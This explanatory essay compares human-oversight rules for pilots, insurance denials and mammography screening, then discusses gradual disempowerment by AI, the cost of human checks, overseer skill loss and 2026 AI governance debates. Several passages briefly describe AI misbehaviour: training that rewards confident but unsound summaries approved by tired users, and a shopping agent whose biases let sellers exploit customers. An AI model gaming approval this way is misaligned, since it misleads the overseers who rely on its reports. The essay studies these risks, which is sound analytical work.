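Dutch and German aerospace researchers studied the cruise proposal for EASA by interviewing manufacturers, surveying people in the industry and running two flight simulator experiments. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes several things a second pilot does better than available equipment. One is noticing that a colleague is ill, which takes another pilot about 90 seconds on average. Eye trackers and heart monitors are less accurate, and a second pilot can also see sweating and ask what is wrong. Software that looks for illogical commands is little help during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for a long time.

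The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulated emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake was corrected only when the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the choice together. But a pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, so the experiments barred the woken pilot from acting or helping to make decisions for the first 15. Most participants found this rule hard to obey, and they thought it especially unrealistic to expect a captain to sit and watch. A more basic problem was that a pilot would be alone for up to two and a half hours and unable to leave the seat, while healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

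EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that the proposal was as safe as flying with two pilots. It did not find the proposal dangerous. The manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of some planned systems, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. The agency put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot, and it has turned to "smart cockpit" technology that would help crews of two. Experience with that technology could later provide the missing evidence for flying with one pilot.

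Pilots' unions have campaigned against the proposal since 2023. Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, an article for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), reports that 190 members of the US House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, said the push for smaller crews had "stalled". At the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, opponents of the change submitted a paper, IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, while supporters submitted none. In December 2026, unions of cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers joined the campaign through their international federation, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

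Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since pilots want to protect their jobs and Airbus wants to sell aircraft. ALPA, the pilots' union, says Airbus presents solo cruising as a remedy for fatigue, and argues that countries with tired pilots should adopt better rules on rest. Rutten and colleagues expected solo cruising to give pilots more chances to sleep but could not tell whether they would be less tired. Their conclusion on safety carries more weight than either side's because they were working for an agency that was exploring the idea with manufacturers.

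### Why the rule has to cover every airline

Suppose a long flight carries 300 passengers and three pilots, and each pilot costs the airline $3,000 for the trip. Flying with two pilots would save $10 a passenger. If only one airline were allowed to do this, it could undercut its rivals by $10 or keep the money, and the others would soon ask their regulators for the same permission. When every airline on the route must carry three pilots, each has to recover the same $10, and none loses passengers to a rival with a smaller crew. Passengers pay for the third pilot but also get the benefit, which few of them could judge when choosing a ticket.

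The saving also depends on other rules. Rutten and colleagues assumed Europe's limits on pilots' working hours would stay as they are, so they expected little economic benefit from solo cruising. Airlines would gain more if regulators also let two pilots work flights that now need three or four.

If Europe allowed solo cruising and the United States did not, a European airline could cross the Atlantic with a smaller crew than its American competitors, unless US authorities refused to let it land. Ambrosi had this kind of pressure in mind when he warned, in remarks reported by AVweb, that foreign regulators might "force our hand". This pressure also explains why the unions put so much effort into ICAO, to which nearly every country belongs.

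The two-pilot rule is easy to enforce at airlines. An inspector can compare the crew list with the people in the cockpit, and a captain who left without a co-pilot would need the cabin crew and ground staff to keep quiet. Exceptions make enforcement harder, because inspectors then have to check whether a flight meets the conditions for using one pilot as well as count the pilots. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew permission to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets with one pilot. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that the FAA cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the existing rules. A month later the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, supported exploring another way to allow single-pilot flights in these jets, according to Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*.

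The rule requiring two pilots in the cockpit guarantees that a second trained person is within reach, but not that both are always paying attention. European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during a flight, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, while the other flies.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

A health insurer can have a doctor sign every denial and still leave the decision to software. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had been doing this for over a decade. Its software checked each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered that test or treatment necessary. Cigna paid the claims that matched and sent the rest to its own doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50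 at a time".

According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, which is about 78 doctors working full time for the two months.

The system, PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), made it profitable to refuse small claims that Cigna used to pay. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, checked by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A proper review would often have cost more than that, so if regulators had required one, Cigna would probably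 have gone back to paying most of these claims instead of hiring dozens of doctors to read them.

Many states required a doctor to approve each denial. Cigna's doctors did so, but they knew almost nothing about the patients, so the company complied only nominally. Its lawyers had approved the system, although some executives doubted it was legal. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said he had previously built something similar at UnitedHealthcare, a rival insurer. He argued that Cigna's system identified claims the company had a right to refuse, and that everyone gains when insurers avoid paying for unnecessary care. An insurer that reviewed each claim properly would have had higher costs than competitors that did not.

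Cigna replied that the report was full of errors. It said PxDx applied to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients had already received them, so nobody went without care. It said 94 percent of the claims PxDx checked were paid automatically, and doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also said the savings went to the employers and other clients whose health plans it ran. If the other 6 percent of claims were all denied, 300,000 denials would imply about five million claims, so Cigna's figures are compatible with the records ProPublica saw.

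Cigna also said that PxDx only matched codes and involved no algorithms or AI. Matching codes against a list is a very simple algorithm, and a doctor who signs whatever it produces adds no more judgement than one who signs the output of an advanced AI system. Cigna maintained that its medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes did not match, but its reply did not explain how they could review a claim in 1.2 seconds.

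Some of the denials were wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test unnecessary. He appealed and lost, then won before an independent reviewer seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 20,000 of 100,000 denials were wrong and patients appealed 5 percent of those, 19,000 wrong denials would go unchallenged.

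### The lawsuit and California's new law

Several of the patients who sued Cigna in California in 2023 could not show that PxDx had handled their claims. A Cigna medical officer testified that every PxDx denial came with a separate letter and that three of the plaintiffs had no such letter on file. They had no evidence to the contrary, so they lost the parts of the case that depended on PxDx, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this difficulty as common in such lawsuits. Patients can see who signed a denial but not how long that person spent on it.

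According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge*, the court let other plaintiffs continue because their insurance plans promised that a "medical director" would decide whether care was necessary. The court did not rule on whether Cigna had broken the law. In August 2026, the two remaining named plaintiffs and Cigna filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking for more time to prepare the case.

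California passed a law on AI in coverage decisions in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed doctor or other health professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse care as medically unnecessary. This requirement predates the law, and patients suing Cigna relied on it in a complaint they filed in June 2024.

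The additions concern the software. According to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, an insurer's AI must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data, and it may not deny, delay or change care by itself. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) notes that the systems must also be auditable. A list like Cigna's, which uses only codes, would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to consider individual circumstances. But the law sets no minimum time for the doctor's review.

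The right to audit may therefore change insurers' behavior more than the requirement for a doctor. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx claims each had handled. A regulator with such records could see that a doctor who denies 60,000 claims in a month is not reading them. Regulators could also check whether the law has changed how insurers work by measuring the time spent per denial, or the share of denials that outside doctors would reverse, since the denial letters could look the same either way. The law doesn't cover everyone, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work.

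### Fewer human readings and more cancers found

One reason to require human decision-makers for airliners and insurance claims is that they catch mistakes. In breast screening, however, a large trial found that a method requiring less human work caught more cancers.

Sweden invites women to mammography screening every one and a half to two years, or every year if their risk is high. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared the standard method, in which two radiologists read each woman's scans, with one in which AI sent most scans to one radiologist and those with the highest estimated risk to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other. They excluded 19 from the analysis, which left 53,043 women with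 AI and 52,872 without, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, while others grew quickly after the scan.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
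|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the other two rows come from epocrates. The 12 percent difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure. The difference in the share of cancers found at screening is unlikely to be due to chance. AI also reduced the radiologists' work. Interim results from the trial, reported by ecancer in January 2026, showed a 44 percent cut in scan readings, which leaves an average of about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

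At these rates, screening found about 338 cancers in the group with AI and 262 in the group without it. A rule requiring two people to read every scan, without AI, would therefore have left roughly 76 more cancers undetected at that appointment among some 53,000 women. This figure probably overstates the harm, because the group with AI had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. The trial did not measure deaths, but the interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large and aggressive tumours, which suggests that at least some of the earlier diagnoses were useful.

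The trial does not support removing radiologists altogether, because at least one still read every scan. A law requiring at least one radiologist to examine each woman's scans would have allowed the new method, but a law requiring two would have prohibited it. Both laws would keep a person involved, but the second would also preserve a division of work from before the AI could help.

### What an inspector can check

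A legislature that wants human judgement can't write that directly into a rule, so it has to require a person to be present, to sign, or to spend a minimum time on each case, or else set a standard for the results.

| What the rule fixes | How to check it | How to comply without judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Presence (two pilots) | Count the crew | Sit in the seat without paying attention |
| Signature (a doctor for each denial) | Read the letter | Sign in batches |
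| Time spent (for example, five minutes per claim) | Examine computer logs | Leave the file open and do something else |
| Results (for example, few missed cancers) | Follow up cases or decide a sample again | Meet the target by causing errors it does not count |

Nobody can assess a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a log showing that average is strong evidence that the doctors didn't try. But a log showing five minutes may only mean that the doctor left the file open while doing something else. Insurers would also have to pay for the doctors' time whether or not the doctors used it well, although that expense would at least discourage insurers from denying small claims in bulk.

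Results come closest to what patients and passengers care about, but they can take a long time and many cases to measure. At the Swedish trial's rate for standard reading, a clinic that screens 5,000 women would expect about nine interval cancers. Twelve could easily be bad luck, and the clinic would not know the number until almost two years after the scans. Only a large programme can tell from its own figures whether a change in reading has made screening worse.

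The problem is even harder for airlines, because fatal accidents are so rare that a regulator could wait years for enough crashes to show whether solo cruising had made them more common. This is a good reason to keep requiring two pilots until manufacturers can show by other means that one is enough, even though the rule cannot ensure that both are alert.

Insurance claims are easier to judge by results, because an outside doctor can decide the same claim again from the same records. Suppose an auditor picks 400 of an insurer's denials at random, and outside doctors would have approved 80 of them. The share of all the insurer's denials that were wrong is then probably between 16 and 24 percent. A fine based on that share would give the insurer a reason to have doctors read the difficult claims but still let it use software for the rest. The auditor would also have to check approvals, since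 an insurer could avoid wrongful denials by paying every claim and passing the cost on to its customers.

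## Keeping people in charge of AI systems when rivals do not

A regulator that audits every insurer in its territory can require them all to have doctors read difficult claims, so none loses customers to the others by doing so. Most firms that use AI have no such protection, and those that have people check an AI system's decisions may have to compete with firms that let the system act alone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this competition could eventually leave people with no real influence over the economy, culture or government, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any AI system rebelling.

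### From firms to states and cultures

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. Institutions also depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms mostly produce what people want because people have money to spend, which they have mainly because firms need their work.

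Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and left people to do others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work. Once AI makes faster and better decisions about investment and supplies, a firm that insists on strict human oversight will lose business and investors to firms that delegate these decisions. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, which reduces people's power as consumers. A growing share of what the economy produces goes to AI operations, such as data centres, instead of to people.

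Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments' need for people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position. If AI also ran its police and army, it would no longer risk officers refusing an order. Governments, like firms, would be under pressure to delegate to AI, because a country that relied on people for its defence could fall behind one that did not.

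The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce and spread most ideas, a harmful idea could keep spreading while it destroyed the communities that adopted it. Each of these changes would make the others harder to reverse, because companies that grow rich from AI can influence laws and public opinion. In the worst case, people could no longer get enough resources to survive.

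Kulveit and colleagues rely on mechanisms and historical analogies, not on measurements of firms that have delegated decisions to AI. Earlier cases best support their claim about firms, since weavers in towns that banned the ribbon loom had to compete with Basel, which used it and came to dominate the trade. Their claims about states hold only if AI replaces nearly all human work, because a government that still needs much of its people's labour has a strong reason to look after them. Their comparison with oil is also uncertain. Norway has stayed democratic with large oil revenues, although it was already a democracy when it found oil and still taxes its citizens' incomes.

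### Objections and replies

One objection is that institutions can correct one another. A state could regulate companies that delegate too much to AI, or tax them and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies also influence the state, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape policy and public attitudes. A state that pays its citizens' incomes also gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. These points show that such checks can fail, but not that they must, since tobacco companies eventually faced high taxes and advertising bans despite their money. However, the voters who supported those measures were also workers and taxpayers whom the state needed.

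*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing. If it is not, the decline may have begun long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that institutions' dependence on people currently prevents something worse, not that present institutions are just or satisfy everyone.

One could also accept the prediction but deny that it describes a disaster. European aristocrats lost much of their power during industrialisation, but many continued to live well, and far more people gained a say in government. Kulveit and colleagues allow for a mild outcome in which people grow richer while their influence declines, but they still consider it an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends. The aristocrats were also safer than people might be under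 AI, because they lost power to other humans, who needed the same food and farmland and had their own reasons to protect property and legal rights.

### What a human check costs

Suppose an AI system completes a task in one minute and a person spends nine minutes checking the result. A rival that skips the check finishes in one minute instead of ten, so it is 10 times as fast. If the AI system becomes 10 times faster, the rival finishes in 0.1 minutes and the firm that checks finishes in 9.1, so the rival is now 91 times as fast. The firm that checks becomes only about 10 percent faster, because the person still needs nine minutes.

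The firm can narrow the gap by checking fewer results. If the machine takes *m* minutes per task, a check takes *h* minutes, and the firm checks a share *f* of its tasks, the rival is faster by a factor of

1 + f × h / m.

| Share of tasks checked | Rival's advantage when the machine takes 1 minute | Rival's advantage when it takes 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 times | 91 times |
| One in ten | 1.9 times | 10 times |
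| One in a hundred | 1.09 times | 1.9 times |

Checking only one task in ten lowers the rival's advantage from 10 to 1.9, but the faster machine raises it to 10 again. To keep it at 1.9, the firm would have to check only one task in a hundred. In general, the share of tasks it checks has to fall as quickly as the machine speeds up.

Which tasks the firm checks also matters. Suppose it handles 10,000 tasks and the AI gets 1 percent of them wrong. In 1,000 of the tasks a mistake costs $10,000, and in the rest it costs $100. Without checks, the firm can expect to lose $109,000. If people check 1,000 tasks at random and catch every mistake they see, they prevent about $10,900 of that loss. If they spend the same time on the 1,000 high-stakes tasks, they prevent $100,000 of it. But the firm has to know in advance which tasks are high-stakes. Checking a small random sample of the others would help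 it find expensive mistakes it did not expect.

A firm can also hire more people to check. When the machine takes six seconds per task, the firm would need 90 people checking at once to match the rival's ten tasks a minute, compared with nine when the machine took a minute. Each result would still arrive nine minutes later than the rival's, which could be ruinous in share trading but hardly matters for a mortgage. In many businesses the main problem is therefore cost. If checkers are paid $60 an hour, a nine-minute check costs $9 however cheap the machine becomes. A mortgage lender can easily afford that, but a company that answers customers' emails for 50 cents each cannot.

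The easiest response is to keep the human check but rush it. If the reviewer spends nine seconds on each task instead of nine minutes, the rival's advantage falls from 91 times to 2.5 times. The firm can still say that a person approves every decision, as Cigna could when its doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial.

### Overseers who lose skill and attention

Even if a firm gives people enough time to check an AI system's work, they may get worse at checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who noticed that automation leaves operators with less practice and less knowledge of what the system is doing, yet they have to take over in rare emergencies, when they most need both.

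Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. An agent may produce plans, messages and file changes faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users often stop checking closely what they approve. In a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

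The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who used AI to help them find growths in the colon. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced the system and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised and compared different patients, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is weaker evidence of lost skill, because people may think less about an essay while a machine is writing it, but lose no lasting ability.

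Poor oversight could also make the AI systems worse. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate a system. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training can favour such summaries even when the work behind them is unsound. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure how often it happens.

Recommended remedies include having users record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, regularly do the work without AI, and rotate between tasks. A firm can also plant known errors, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If a checker catches only 30 of 50 planted errors, they are probably missing about 40 percent of similar real ones too. But most of these remedies take time, which makes a careful firm even slower. Checking only the high-stakes tasks saves time but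 gives people less practice with ordinary ones, so it can worsen the loss of skill.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine gives its user a page to assess, whereas an AI agent asks the user to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. This is their answer to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They also respond to the hope that AI systems will become reliable enough to need no oversight. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that even a very capable agent will sometimes do the wrong thing because people's needs can conflict.

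A human check may not make an AI system's results better. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and a person corrects 80 of these but wrongly changes 2 percent of the 9,900 good ones. The number of mistakes rises from 100 to 218. In centaur chess, where people play with the help of engines, the engines improved until their human partners could seldom add anything. Once human checks no longer improve accuracy, there has to be another reason for keeping people in charge, such as the right of those affected to have a person answer for the decision.

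### Why a firm might keep checking

A firm can save money by having people check an AI's work when errors cost more than delay. If the AI makes a mistake in 1 percent of tasks and a person catches 80 percent of these without adding new ones, a $9 check is worthwhile when the average mistake costs the firm more than $1,125. If a better AI makes a mistake in only 0.1 percent of tasks, the average mistake must cost more than $11,250 to justify the same check. The business case for checking therefore weakens as AI becomes more reliable, except where a single mistake could be disastrous.

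The calculation includes only losses that the firm bears. If customers suffer the harm and can recover only half of it in court, the harm must be twice as large before the firm gains from checking. Strong liability law removes this difference. Insurance can have the same effect, because an insurer that expects fewer claims from careful firms can charge them less. But neither protects human control for its own sake. If insurers found from claims records that AI made fewer expensive mistakes when nobody intervened, they would have reason to charge extra for keeping people involved.

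Some buyers want a person who can explain a decision and take responsibility for it. A hospital or government department might pay more for such a service, much as chess audiences pay to watch people play, but it would need a way to verify that a person had done the work. Law is more dependable than buyers' preferences where it binds every competitor, as the two-pilot rule does for airlines on the same route.

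Firms and consumers that delegate decisions to AI can also become easier to exploit. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated an online shop in which an AI agent chose products for customers. The agent had biases like those measured in real systems, especially a preference for products near the top of a list. When the shop and its sellers each learned by trial and error what earned them most, customers' average benefit (quality minus price) fell by 37 percent. When only the sellers learned and the shop still ranked products by quality, customers did slightly better than before. The agent was a formula standing in for a language model, and developers may be able to reduce its biases. Still, the result suggests that buyers who compare products themselves could sometimes do better than those who delegate.

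AI developers face some of the strongest pressure to delegate, yet people are still involved in much of their work. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, said that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Both figures can hold because a person can direct a change without writing any of the code. A brief instruction might count as steering, so the DeepMind figure does not show that people carefully read 88 percent of the changes. But it suggests why people's time still limits how fast the work gets done. In the earlier example, if 88 percent of tasks still took nine minutes of a person's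 time, the average task would take 8.9 minutes instead of 10.

### Rules in Europe, at Microsoft and in the G20

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them for effective human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues explain that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying on the system too much, and override or reverse what it does. The Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision or spend a minimum time on it. However, when a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, two people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

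These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also covers foreign companies that sell such systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there, so it can bind every company competing for European customers. It protects European firms less when they compete abroad, where local rivals may not have to follow it.

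Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, covers far fewer competitors, since it applies to the company's in-house AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). It is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and would have to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. If Microsoft follows the code, customers who care only about finished work may prefer a rival's less restrained model. The code also governs how models behave but not how customers supervise them, and someone still has to notice when a model should be stopped.

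On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check their work; and the public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards, but so far the compact has no agreed text or penalties.

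Burnham hopes leaders will sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, so an agreement binding all its members would cover most of the relevant competitors. But US President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Without the United States, the remaining members would be like Schelling's whalers, who cannot protect the whales if too many others keep hunting.

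Kulveit and colleagues support laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries accept the cost, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least control.

### The 2026 dispute over ceding decisions

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should hand to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in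 February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Other executives had already spoken against such a transfer without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had said at Harvard in October that the AI industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people held this view because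 they thought the change was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", in a post quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control without substantially changing what they built. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with this criticism, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios, which published the original report, stood by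 it.

The executives have stated similar positions on governing society, and all of them sell systems that automate more and more work. The theory of gradual disempowerment suggests that Amodei's distinction may be hard to maintain, because governing also consists of tasks. A minister may still sign every law after AI systems have proposed the policy, drafted the text and advised on what existing law means. Competition can also move the boundary. Amodei said in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first, and those adversaries could reason the same way about democracies.
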